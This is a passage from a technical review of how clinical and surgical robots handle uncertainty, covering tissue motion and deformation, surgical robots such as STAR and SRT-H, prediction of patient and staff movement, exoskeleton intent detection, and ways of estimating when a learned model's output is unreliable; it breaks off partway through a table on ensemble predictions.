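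Their method uses blood pressure as the outside signal. A catheter measures the pressure in the heart's upper chambers, a mechanical model converts it into movement of the surface, and three cameras supply measurements that correct the result. In equations,

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + B(uₖ + w) + d

yₖ = Hxₖ + v + e

Here xₖ is the displacement of the heart's surface at step k, uₖ is the input from the pressure reading, and yₖ is the camera measurement. The matrices A and B describe how the surface moves, and H describes how the cameras view it. The terms w and v are noise, while d and e are systematic errors, such as those caused by a badly calibrated camera or a simplified model of the heart muscle. Engineers know only the limits of these systematic errors.

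The distinction between noise and bias had a large effect in a simulation by Bogatyrenko and colleagues. With noise alone, at a standard deviation of about 0.03 mm, the true position stayed within three standard deviations of the estimate. When they added a bias of 0.1 mm, the true position fell outside that range. Their method assumes only that the bias lies between −0.12 and +0.12 mm. It carries the whole range of possible estimates from step to step, then adds three standard deviations at each end. If the limits on the bias are right, the true position has at least a 99.73% probability of lying within the resulting band.

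The drawback is that the band is wide. For a single reading with these figures, it would extend about 0.2 mm to either side, twice the error the surgery allows.

Bogatyrenko and colleagues leave irregular heartbeats out of their error limits, so the 99.73% figure does not apply to those beats. Their model has an advantage over one that assumes a fixed rhythm, because an early beat appears in the pressure signal. But the heart has had less time to fill before an early beat, so its surface may move differently for the same pressure.

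### Tissue that the instrument deforms

Mechanical models of deformation are based on physics. A mass-spring model treats an organ as a grid of points joined by springs and calculates how the points move when an instrument pulls one of them. It is fast, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints*, call it inaccurate for large deformations, because springs don't capture how continuous tissue behaves under strain. A finite-element model divides the organ into small blocks and solves, in the simplest case, Ku = f, where f is the vector of forces, u is the vector of displacements, and the matrix K describes how stiff the blocks are and where they are attached.

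The result is only as accurate as K. A strip of tissue 30 mm long with a cross-section of 1 cm², fixed at one end and pulled with a force of 0.1 N, stretches by FL/(EA), where F is the force, L the length, E the stiffness and A the cross-section. It stretches 2.5 mm if its stiffness is 12 kilopascals, but only 1 mm if it is 30 kilopascals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, used this range of stiffness for rabbit organs in a simulator, without fitting it to the animal. They used the simulator to compare candidate control programs, and rough values may be enough for that. A robot that relied on the same values to place a cut could be off by more than a millimetre. Attachments are even harder to model, because the membranes that tie an organ to its neighbours are often hidden, and K changes whenever the surgeon cuts one.

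A robot can estimate how tissue responds to its gripper without needing stiffness values, by updating the estimate from live images. The robot moves its gripper a little, the camera shows how far a point on the tissue moves, and software estimates the ratio of the tissue's movement to the gripper's. With several points and directions, the ratio becomes a matrix J, and Δx ≈ JΔr, where Δr is the gripper's movement and Δx is the tissue's.

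Suppose a 2 mm pull moves the edge of a wound by 1 mm, a ratio of 0.5. Moving the edge another 5 mm should then take a 10 mm pull. If a hidden membrane tightens after the first 2 mm and the ratio drops to 0.1, a robot that makes the whole movement at once stretches the tissue several millimetres more than planned, while one that moves in 2 mm steps detects the change after one or two steps. For this reason, He and colleagues say the approach works well when the instruments move slowly.

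Learned models replace the ratio with a neural network, which can represent large and curved deformations. Some keep learning during the task, but He and colleagues point out that such a network may fail when an outside force suddenly acts on the tissue, because it has almost no data from the new situation. Their method trains a program by trial and error on tissue with hidden attachments and obstacles. The program pulls straight towards the goal when the way is clear and switches to a learned strategy near an obstacle. It picks another grasping point if the predicted chance of success from the current one is below 0.8, and it stops when the tissue has stretched too far too often. The method worked in simulation, but its value in a patient depends on how closely the simulated mechanics match those of real tissue.

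### STAR: stitching bowel in live pigs

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that handled both breathing motion and tissue deformation in living animals. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed two ends of small bowel together through keyhole openings. The join has to be watertight, and the bowel is soft, slippery and always moving slightly.

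*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the special endoscope STAR depended on, which combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light to detect fluorescent markers on the tissue. Software used the markers and the 3D surface to plan where each stitch should go. To follow breathing, the researchers trained a neural network on 9,294 examples of tissue motion from earlier procedures, according to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Robot Improves Surgical Precision Using AI*. The software also checked whether the bowel had changed shape between stitches, so that it could adjust the plan. In a commentary on the work, De Momi adds that STAR could detect tool failures and control the camera's movement.

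Saeidi (2021) reports in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* that STAR's stitches on bowel outside the body were more consistent and more accurate than those of expert surgeons. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, reports experiments in only four living pigs and still classes STAR as preclinical.

*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live tests STAR placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, with an average "suture hesitancy", a measure of repeated attempts, of 0.34 per stitch. These figures are consistent with about one stitch in three needing one more try. They count attempts at a stitch, not human interventions, and a repeat by the robot burdens the surgeon much less than a repeat by hand. But a second try still means an extra needle hole or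 extra handling of the bowel, and an unsupervised robot would need a reliable way to recognise that the first had failed.

### SRT-H: different gallbladders, held still

STAR followed a plan engineers had structured in advance. SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins system that completed its procedure on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, learned from demonstrations and used a standard da Vinci arm with ordinary colour cameras. Its 17 tasks make up one phase of gallbladder removal. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the bile duct and cuts it, then does the same to the artery, returning to a resting position after each clip or cut.

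*SRT-H* (2025), written by the researchers who built the system, explains why they gave it two layers. In a long procedure, every task has to succeed. If each of 17 tasks worked 98% of the time and the robot could not retry, it would complete the whole sequence in only 71% of attempts. So the researchers accepted that the robot would make mistakes and trained it to recover from them.

Every 3 seconds, the upper layer examines the five most recent endoscope images and issues an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip. It also decides whether the robot needs a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower layer turns the chosen instruction and the current images into about 2 seconds of movement. To teach recovery, the people recording demonstrations deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, such as beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, and then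 showed how to get out of them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts about 5,155 such recoveries among more than 18,000 demonstrations.

In the eight test runs, the robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. *SRT-H* shows errors in which the clip applier approached both tubes at once or overshot its target, or the gripper missed the gallbladder. Each time, the upper layer issued a correction and the robot continued. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, and the robot took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon.

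*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper layer chose the next step correctly 97% of the time and recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because a wrong correction usually does no damage, and the upper layer can issue a better one 3 seconds later. This doesn't apply to the cut, which can't be undone. Krieger, one of the researchers, described the self-correction to Science Friday as a way to adapt to small displacements, with a surgeon ready to take over if something unforeseen happened.

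The 18,000 recorded demonstrations come from only 34 gallbladders. The team used clips that did not lock and scissors that did not close, so they could repeat each task many times on the same tissue. The thousands of recordings help the system learn how to move a gripper, but they give it only 34 examples of how ducts and arteries vary. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the specimens because the artery crossed the duct or branched unusually. A surgeon has to deal with such cases, and a robot that has learned to expect two separate tubes might clip the wrong one. Whether the robot could recognise such a case as unfamiliar is a separate problem.

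The setup also removed other kinds of variation. Before recording the demonstrations, Hansen and colleagues dissected the tissue by hand until both tubes were clearly visible. The camera stayed still, a third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp on the duct kept the bile in.

In one test, the researchers spread red dye over the tissue to imitate blood. The robot had never trained on tissue that looked like this but still performed well, which is good evidence that it can cope with a change of colour alone. Real bleeding also pools, hides the duct and continues until someone stops it, and none of the 17 tasks involves finding or closing a bleeding vessel. Breathing is untested too. A single planned movement lasts two seconds, half of a 4-second breath, so the duct could move from one end of its range to the other before the movement ends.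 The robot might compensate by looking again partway through, or it might keep lagging behind the duct, as a beam without prediction would.

### A learned policy in live rabbits

In 2026, Yee and colleagues tested a learned control program, or policy, in living animals. Surgeons first removed the appendixes of four anaesthetised rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. The researchers trained the policy on 849 recordings from these operations. The policy then controlled two robot arms on four other rabbits, with an electrical cutting tool switched on and a surgeon supervising.

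The policy completed the operation in three of the four animals, with 15 to 34 seconds of continuous control from the approach to the cut. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over control of the left arm while it was in an awkward position, and a controller that guards the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

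These rabbits were breathing and had blood flow, so the result covers some of the conditions that SRT-H left out. But complications had little time to develop in half a minute, and the study did not test the policy during serious bleeding.

Yee and colleagues also measured how much training on dead tissue helps with live tissue. With only a quarter of the live recordings, a policy first trained on rabbit cadavers had a lower prediction error than one that was not (1.221 against 1.413). With all the live recordings, the advantage was much smaller (1.157 against 1.173), and both versions passed the same acceptance tests. This suggests that demonstrations on dead tissue are useful for initial training when live ones are scarce, but are a poor replacement for them. The evidence is limited to one operation in one species, and the same researchers found that a low prediction error did not make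 a policy safer in simulation.

### A different endoscope, a blocked corridor

A change of equipment caused Yee and colleagues more trouble than the rabbits' anatomy did. Their policy requires the current phase of the operation as an input. There are four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutter, and cutting. A separate program was meant to identify the phase from the video. With the endoscope used in the robot's operations, it agreed with the surgeon in only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as choosing among the four at random. The surgeon therefore set the phase by pressing a key.

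The design made the error worse. Because the phases always come in the same order, the program could only move forwards, so it could not recover from a premature jump. In an earlier test on a cadaver, it had reached the final phase within a median of 10.6 seconds. In simulation, 81% of runs reached and gripped the tissue without a safety violation when the correct phase was supplied, compared with 25% when the phase came from a program trained on the demonstration videos. The part of the policy that controls the arms used images from the same unfamiliar endoscope and still completed three operations. A change in the room can disable one component and leave another working, and only a test of the whole system under the new conditions can show which.

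Hospital delivery robots face larger changes, such as the shifting kitchen routines that Ait Ameur and colleagues describe. A typical delivery robot locates itself by comparing laser scans with a stored map of the walls. A second layer of the map records temporary obstacles. For each small square of floor, software stores the log-odds that something occupies it, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. Suppose each scan that hits an object adds 0.85 and each clear scan subtracts 0.4. After ten hits on a parked bed, the value is 8.5, or a probability of 99.98%. Once the bed has gone, the robot needs 22 clear scans to bring the probability below 50%.

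A robot can detect that an obstacle has gone within a couple of seconds if it is there to scan the area. But a robot that has marked a corridor as blocked will take a detour, where it can't scan the corridor. Designers therefore have the robot delete temporary obstacles from its map after a set time. If that time is too short, the robot keeps returning to a corridor that is still blocked, and if it is too long, the robot takes unnecessary detours.

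Crowding also makes it harder for the robot to find its position from the scans. People standing around it hide the walls, so it has to rely on counting wheel turns, which accumulates error with every slip. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait until the walls come back into view, but in a narrow corridor it may then block a patient's bed, and someone has to move the robot.

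## Unpredictable behaviour of patients and staff

Clinical robots work around patients and staff whose movements and intentions are hard to predict. A patient may flinch when a needle breaks the skin, cough, have a spasm, or turn to answer a nurse while a robot is bringing a spoon to their mouth. An exoskeleton has to infer from faint muscle signals that its wearer wants to take a step. An assistant may reach across the instruments for a swab. A surgeon who asks for the camera to go left could mean the patient's left or the left of the screen.

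Some uncertainty about the behaviour of patients and staff is easier to reduce than the rest. The timing of a cough is largely random (aleatoric), but a person in an exoskeleton knows whether they want to step, so a clearer signal would resolve the robot's uncertainty. If a surgeon's camera command is ambiguous, the robot can ask, and the surgeon can clarify it in a second or two. If the robot instead guesses between two equally likely meanings, it will move the wrong way half the time.

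### A needle robot that cannot tell when the patient moves

*Semi-automatic puncture robotic system based on real-time multi-modal image fusion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps a doctor put a needle into the liver. Its arm holds an ultrasound probe against the abdomen and sweeps it for 10 seconds. Software then takes about 30 seconds to match the liver's blood vessels to an earlier CT scan. The robot sets the angle and depth of a needle guide, and the doctor pushes the needle in.

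The system measures the position of the robot's arm but not that of the patient, so it neither detects nor corrects for a patient who shifts after the registration. The team has to fix the patient in place again and repeat the sweep and the registration. This takes little effort once someone has noticed the movement, but the doctor has to spot it on the live ultrasound image. A force sensor on the probe follows the breathing and stops the system if the probe presses too hard, but the force may hardly change if the patient slides sideways under the probe.

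In 12 attempts on three pigs, the needle ended up 2.5 mm from its target on average and never more than 3.0 mm away. The pigs were under general anaesthetic, and an assistant paused the ventilator for each insertion, so they could not flinch, cough or breathe out early. The accuracy figures therefore apply to a patient who stays still. A doctor would ask a conscious patient to hold their breath and rely on them to keep holding it.

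### People react to the robot

A person's behaviour can depend on what the robot does. For example, a patient may sit still for a slow arm but pull away from a fast one. Sensor noise is different, since a tracking camera has the same noise however fast the robot is about to move. A sensor model therefore has the form P(z | x), the probability of reading z when the true state is x, while a model of a person needs the form P(a | x, r), where a is the person's action and r is the robot's.

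Recorded data is less reliable for predicting patients' behaviour when that behaviour depends on how the robot moves. Suppose engineers film a hundred patients with a slow feeding robot, train a model on the recordings, and use its good predictions to justify making the robot approach faster. Patients may react differently to the faster robot, and the model has no examples of that.

People also adapt to a robot's mistakes. *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit* describes participants who steered a cursor by moving an arm in a powered sleeve that sometimes misread their intentions. A few rushed through the parts of the task where errors were easy to avoid, or tensed opposing muscles to soften the effect of an error. Many exoskeletons detect the wearer's intention from muscle activity, so this tensing could alter the signal that controls them.

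### Everywhere a person could be

The most cautious way to model human movement is to disregard intention and calculate a reachable set, which contains every place that a person, or part of a person, could occupy within a given time. If a hand can move at up to v metres per second in any direction, after t seconds it must be within vt metres of where it started, plus the error in measuring the starting point. The safety standard ISO 13855 assumes a speed of 2 metres per second. At that speed, a robot that needs 0.4 seconds to stop would have to treat everything within 80 cm of the hand as possibly occupied.

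The reachable set covers a flinch as well as a deliberate reach, as long as neither is faster than the assumed speed. People sometimes move faster than that. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) reports hand movements that averaged 0.17 metres per second but peaked at 7.4, although a jump in the tracking may explain the peak.

The reachable set alone is of little use for a robot that has to touch the patient. At the standard speed, a person's head can reach a spoon 5 cm from their lips in 25 milliseconds, so a robot that had to stay outside the set could never deliver the food. Robots that must touch the patient have to limit the harm contact can do, or use a narrower prediction.

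### A learned range of likely motions

A model trained on recordings of people can predict where someone will probably go and put a range around the prediction. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for robots that share a workspace with a person. Cameras locate 13 of the person's joints, and a neural network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds. Software then draws a sphere around each predicted joint position. It sets the sphere's size by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to cover the actual positions at a chosen average rate, in this case 99.99%.

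The median volume of these spheres was 7.6 times smaller than that of the reachable set at 2 metres per second, though the radius only fell by about half, from about 55 cm to 28 cm. The true position fell outside the learned range 1.6 times in 10,000, slightly more often than intended, and outside the reachable set 5 times in a million.

Thumm and colleagues also estimated how often such misses would lead to a dangerous contact. In 1.3% of the predictions, at least one joint left its sphere. They replayed these failures 265 billion times in simulation, with the person at random positions within 10 metres of a robot arm. Four replays ended in a contact that the safety check had not prevented. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

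That figure is low largely because the simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. A robot that feeds someone or holds a probe on the abdomen has the person within reach all the time, so a miss would be much more likely to matter. The researchers also removed every test movement faster than 2 metres per second, which would exclude the quickest flinches and spasms. One person supplied all the test recordings, and another supplied the recordings that set the size of the spheres. The guarantee holds only if new movements resemble those recordings, and a patient with a tremor or stiff limbs may move quite differently. In a non-clinical test on a real arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it.

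Busellato and colleagues vary the distance a robot keeps from a person's hand according to how uncertain the hand's predicted path is. Their trained network predicts the path over the next second, with a spread for each point. The robot keeps a minimum distance d plus an extra distance s, which grows with the spread along the line between hand and robot. Because s can never exceed d, the total is at most 2d. A control barrier function enforces this distance by changing any command that would take the robot out of a defined safe region.

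Two experiments compared the method with a controller that uses only the hand's current position and with one that uses a prediction but ignores its uncertainty. In one, a second robot jerked a wooden hand upwards in exactly the same way each time. In the other, a person copied that movement while the robot passed them an object. A violation means the robot came more than 10 mm inside its safety boundary.

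| Controller | Violations per run, wooden hand | Violations per run, person | Time for the task, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position only | 43.0 | 94.3 | 5.84 s |
| Prediction without uncertainty | 13.3 | 34.3 | 5.65 s |
| Prediction with uncertainty | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.34 s |

The robot with the variable margin was also slightly faster, perhaps because it made fewer detours. To test the margin's contribution, the researchers switched off the extra distance and left the rest of their controller unchanged. Violations with the wooden hand rose from 0.2 to 7.0 per run, which suggests that the wider margin had prevented most of them.

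The only tests with a person were three runs per controller with one operator, who made a movement agreed in advance. For predictions one second ahead, the network's 99% range contained the true position 97.6% of the time, so it missed more than twice as often as it should have. The controller can also relax its limits when it finds no movement that satisfies all of them, so it does not strictly guarantee the minimum distance. Busellato and colleagues designed it for factories, and the experiments included no patients.

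### The noisily rational model

Predictions can also start from what a person is trying to do. The noisily rational model assumes that people usually choose the action that best serves their goal, but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(βQ)

To calculate the probability that a person will take each available action, software computes exp(βQ) for every action and divides each result by their sum. Q is the action's value for reaching the goal that the robot has assumed, and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions.

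Suppose a visitor walking towards a lift can go straight on or step aside, and going straight on has a value 1 higher than stepping aside. The probability of going straight on is then 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is about 95% when β = 3, about 62% when β = 0.5, and 50% when β = 0.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person, rather than of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the movement will fit the robot's model poorly if the robot has not detected the spill. The robot's software therefore keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities every time the person moves.

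Suppose the software considers only two values, starting with a probability of 80% for β = 3 and 20% for β = 0.5. The visitor then steps aside, which had a probability of 4.7% under β = 3 and 37.8% under β = 0.5. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching probability of the step gives 0.038 and 0.076, so the probability of β = 3 falls to 0.038/(0.038 + 0.076), or about 33%.

| Surprising steps so far | Probability of β = 3 | Predicted chance of going straight on next |
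|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 33% | 73% |
| 2 | 6% | 64% |

A lower β widens the area the robot must avoid. Fisac and colleagues' robot rejects any position where the chance of a collision is above 1%. With β = 3, the chance that the visitor steps to the side twice in a row is about 0.2%, so the robot may plan a path through the spot two steps to the side. With β = 0.5, the chance is about 14%, and the robot must avoid that spot. Fisac and colleagues also let the probabilities of the different β values drift back towards one another over time, so old surprises count for less.

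Sixteen people made 48 recorded walks, which were replayed to a simulated drone that had to cross the same room. When people walked straight to a goal given to the drone's software, adjusting β made little difference. When they avoided a spill that was missing from the drone's map, the drone with an adjustable β kept farther from them and arrived sooner than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a goal the software had not been given, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

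This method helps with behaviour that lasts, such as a visitor wandering while on the phone, but does little for a flinch, which may be over before the software has updated β. Even a low β spreads the probability only over actions that the designers included. The people in Fisac and colleagues' model either walk at about 1 metre per second or stand still, so the predicted chance of a sudden run is zero at every β. The model also assumes that people ignore the robot, which may be reasonable for a small drone but seldom for a robot arm at the bedside.

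### Acting in order to learn a person's intention

A robot can learn from how people react to it. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) developed a method that takes this into account when choosing each action. The robot can't observe a person's intention directly, so the method assigns a probability to each possibility. An ordinary planner updates these probabilities after the person has moved, but this method also predicts how the person might respond to each candidate action and what each response would reveal. Engineers call this dual control, because the same action moves the robot and gathers information. An exact calculation would take far too long, so the software samples a limited number of possible futures.

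In an illustrative example, a delivery robot meets a visitor in a narrow corridor, and there is a 50% chance that the visitor will give way. Waiting for the visitor to pass takes 10 seconds. Driving on takes 4 seconds if the visitor gives way and 20 if the two end up face to face, an average of 12. The robot could also edge forward for 1 second and watch how the visitor responds. If the robot can then tell with certainty what the visitor will do, it drives on in half the cases and waits in the other half, for an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 seconds. Edging forward is then the best choice, although the movement itself brings the robot almost no closer to its destination.

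A safety override is always active and, when a dangerous event is imminent, replaces the planned action with a fallback such as hard braking. The planner also accounts for the disruption that future overrides would cause, so the robot avoids positions where an unlikely move by the other party would force an emergency manoeuvre. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) proposed this approach in *SHARP* and tested it in simulated driving against human trajectories recorded on real roads. In these simulations, it performed better than a planner that ignored the override.

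Hu, Isele and colleagues tested the combined method in simulated driving and on one-tenth-scale model cars, but none of the tests was clinical. Drivers expect other cars to edge forward and can brake or steer away, whereas a patient in bed may be unable to move aside or may not understand what the robot is doing.

The override's protection is only as good as its assumptions about how the person will move. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* notes that a robot learning by exploration can likewise stay safe only with respect to its own model of the human. Engineers know much less about how far and how fast a particular patient's arm will jerk in a spasm than about the physical limits on how sharply a car can turn.

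A robot can test how a patient will react, but whether the test is acceptable depends mostly on what it does to the patient. A feeding robot can hold the spoon 20 cm away and wait to see whether the person opens their mouth. Human carers do much the same, and the person can refuse by doing nothing. An exoskeleton could give the leg a small push and measure whether the wearer resists. Therapists also move patients' limbs to test them, but a quick stretch can set off a spasm in someone with spasticity, a condition in which muscles tighten when stretched. The test could then cause the movement that the robot was trying to predict. Nudging a needle to find out whether the patient will flinch would be indefensible.

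Edging forward looked good in the corridor because the calculation included only time. If startling the visitor counts as much as a 3-second delay, the average for edging forward rises from 8 to 11 seconds, and waiting becomes the better choice. A planner will ignore discomfort unless its designers assign it a penalty, and nobody has an obvious way to set that penalty for a frightened patient. In most cases the robot should ask, or give the patient a button. The case for probing is stronger when a patient cannot speak or press anything, but such a patient also cannot easily object, so someone should agree to it in advance on their behalf.

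### When an exoskeleton misreads its wearer

An exoskeleton can miss a movement that the wearer intends or start one that the wearer doesn't. Nassour, Berberich and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping*, working with a man whose right hand was almost completely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. He could still tense one muscle that bends the thumb. Electrodes on his skin picked up the muscle's electrical activity, and a soft robotic glove closed or opened his hand in response.

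In a computer game, a man had to tense a muscle within half a second of each cue. The system detected 97.1% of his attempts to start a grasp but only 82.4% of his attempts to end one, so it missed about one in six attempts to let go. Such a miss would be more serious if he were holding a hot cup than if he were holding a fork.

The researchers set the detector to respond to weak signals because the patient strongly preferred a glove that sometimes closed by mistake to one that did nothing when he wanted to grasp. This setting produced a false trigger rate of 5.4% while he was resting. They then added a neural network that examines a longer stretch of the signal after each trigger and can cancel a mistaken grasp within 500 milliseconds. On recorded data, this cut the rate to 0.4% without cancelling any grasp he intended.

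Acting quickly and correcting afterwards suits a soft robotic glove, because half a second of unwanted closing usually does little harm. A leg exoskeleton, however, could lift the wearer's foot off the ground in that time.

Part of the uncertainty was epistemic. A network trained on signals from 15 healthy people had a false-trigger rate of 9.4% on the patient's signals, while one trained on his own signals had a rate of 3.3%. But ALS changes the signals as it progresses, so a model that fits the patient now may fit him less well later.

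Harder tasks lead to more errors. *A muscle synergies-based controller to drive a powered upper-limb exoskeleton* reports that software correctly identified the wearer's intended reaching direction, out of eight, in only 48.7% of attempts, because neighbouring directions produce very similar muscle activity. This was still well above the 18.1% that the researchers took as the limit of guesswork. *Neural activity modulations and motor recovery following brain-exoskeleton interface mediated stroke rehabilitation* followed ten stroke survivors who triggered an exoskeleton with their brain signals over 12 sessions, and four exceeded 90% accuracy in the last five sessions.

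A leg exoskeleton controlled by brain signals can score well and still make many errors. *Sensory Integration in Human Movement* rates up to 0.5 unwanted walking commands per minute as excellent, which could mean 30 in an hour of rest. Most researchers do not report such errors. *Intention Prediction for Active Upper-Limb Exoskeletons in Industrial Applications* reviewed studies mostly on rehabilitation or assistance and found only one that gave false positives for detecting an intended movement. All the evaluations took place in laboratories, with six participants on average, most of them healthy.

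### Feeding and dressing

Nassour and colleagues' patient used the glove to hold a fork and bring it to his own mouth, so the device did not have to predict where his head would be. A feeding robot that carries the food to a person's mouth has to make that prediction. The mouth is about 10 cm in front of the axis on which the head turns, so a 30° turn moves it by roughly 5 cm. If the turn takes half a second and the robot's camera and software lag by 0.2 seconds, the robot aims the spoon about 2 cm away from the mouth during the turn, which is enough to hit a lip or a tooth. The robot can wait until the head stops moving, but a person with a constant tremor may never hold still for long enough.

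When a robot dresses someone, the sleeve hides the arm from the camera just as the robot gets close to it. In *Tracking Human Pose During Robot-Assisted Dressing using Single-Axis Capacitive Proximity Sensing*, Erickson, Collier and colleagues (2018) fitted the robot's gripper with a sensor that detects the body electrically through the cloth. The robot used the measured distance to follow the arm as it moved. It pulled the sleeves of a hospital gown and a cardigan onto the right arms of ten participants, even though they moved and its first estimate of the arm's position was far off. The sensor measures distance along only one axis, so it detects sideways movement poorly. If an elbow suddenly bends inside the sleeve, the cloth can also catch and pull on the arm while the gripper is still at a safe distance from the skin.

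## Estimating when a learned prediction is unreliable

If SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, encountered one of the unusual arteries left out of its training data, its network would still produce an output, so the software would need some sign that this output was doubtful.

### Why the network's own confidence is a poor warning

A network that labels a tube as duct or artery first calculates a score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities:

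p(duct) = exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here s₁ is the score for duct and s₂ the score for artery. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the network cannot give both labels a low probability, even if the image shows neither. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, and scores of 6 and 1 give a probability of 99.3% for duct. If glare doubles the strength of every feature in an unfamiliar image, and the last layer of the network only adds up weighted features, the scores double to 12 and 2. The probability of duct then rises to 99.995%, although the glare contains no information about the tube.

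Training makes this worse because it usually rewards a high probability for the correct label, which keeps pushing the scores apart even after the network labels every training image correctly. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number that developers choose using held-out cases. Dividing by 2 lowers the 99.3% to 92.4%, which may match the true accuracy on familiar images, but the image with glare would still get 99.3%. The same paper cites a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which such corrections fell short once the data changed, while ensembles stayed calibrated.

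Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tested whether output probabilities can be used to detect failures in a network that outlines instruments in video of robotic surgery. They counted a frame as a failure if the overlap between the predicted and true outlines was less than 75% of their combined area. They then calculated how often a failed frame received a higher risk score than a correct one, which would be 50% by chance. The rate was 51% for scores based on the network's highest output probability and 48% for scores based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. A separate monitor reached 79% by combining 22 quantities, including the shape of the outline, the sharpness of the image and the change since the previous frame. The test frames came from only three operations, so the 95% interval for the monitor runs from 69% to 99%.

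The result was different for SAM2, a general-purpose model with no extra training on surgery. It failed in 51% of frames, and entropy ranked its frames correctly 99% of the time, compared with 93% for the monitor. Some networks' predictions do become more uncertain when they are wrong, but developers have to measure this for each network.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses earlier measurements to predict a quantity and estimate the variance of that prediction. The variance, a measure of uncertainty, grows as the input gets farther from the measured ones. The designer supplies the measurements and a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are.

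Take a robot that predicts how far a needle bends at a given depth. Before any measurement, the designer assumes a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the kernel makes similarity fade over about 20 mm of depth:

k(x, x′) = 4 exp(−(x − x′)²/800)

With a single measurement at depth x₁, whose noise has a variance of 0.04 mm², the variance at a new depth x is

4 − k(x, x₁)²/(4 + 0.04)

If the measurement was at a depth of 50 mm, the standard deviation is 0.53 mm at 55 mm and 1.98 mm at 90 mm. The value at 90 mm is almost as large as it was before the measurement, and a robot should report this much uncertainty when it has no data nearby.

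An exact Gaussian process calculation with n measurements takes roughly n³ steps, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Developers therefore use approximations for large datasets. Gaussian processes also work best with a few well-chosen inputs, so they are poorly suited to endoscope images with a million pixels.

Gaussian processes typically fail because of the designer's choice of kernel and inputs. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. In a scarred liver, the needle might bend three times as much at 55 mm, but the calculated standard deviation would still be 0.53 mm because depth is the only input.

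### Dropout at run time

Many developers train a network with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of its units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally they disable dropout when training ends. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different output each time it processes the same image, and they can use the spread over, say, 30 passes as a measure of uncertainty.

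This method needs only one trained network, but the network has to make 30 passes. If each pass takes 20 milliseconds, running them one after another takes 0.6 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that corrects its path several times a second. A graphics processor can run many passes at once if it has enough memory.

The spread also depends on how many units the designer switches off. In a single layer that adds up weighted inputs, the variance is proportional to q/(1 − q), where q is the fraction switched off. If the weights stay the same, raising q from 10% to 50% multiplies the variance by nine, even though the patient and the training data are unchanged. All 30 outputs also come from one set of learned weights, so if the network has learned to recognise veins by a misleading feature, most of the passes will probably use it too.

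### Ensembles, and three models that agree

An ensemble avoids part of that problem by training several models separately, from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. Each model receives the same input. With M models and predictions y₁ to y_M, the software calculates

mean: ȳ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ

variance: V = (1/M) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Suppose that three models estimate the depth of a vein for a robot that draws blood.

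| Patient | Three predictions | Mean | Variance | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 12.0, 12.2, 12.4 mm | 12.2 mm | 0.027 mm² | 12.3 mm |
| Unfamiliar, models disagree | 9.0, 12.0, 15.0 mm | 12.0 mm | 6.0 mm² | 14.0 mm |
| Unfamiliar, models agree | 12.1, 12.2, 12.3 mm | 12.2 mm | 0.007 mm² | 16.0 mm |

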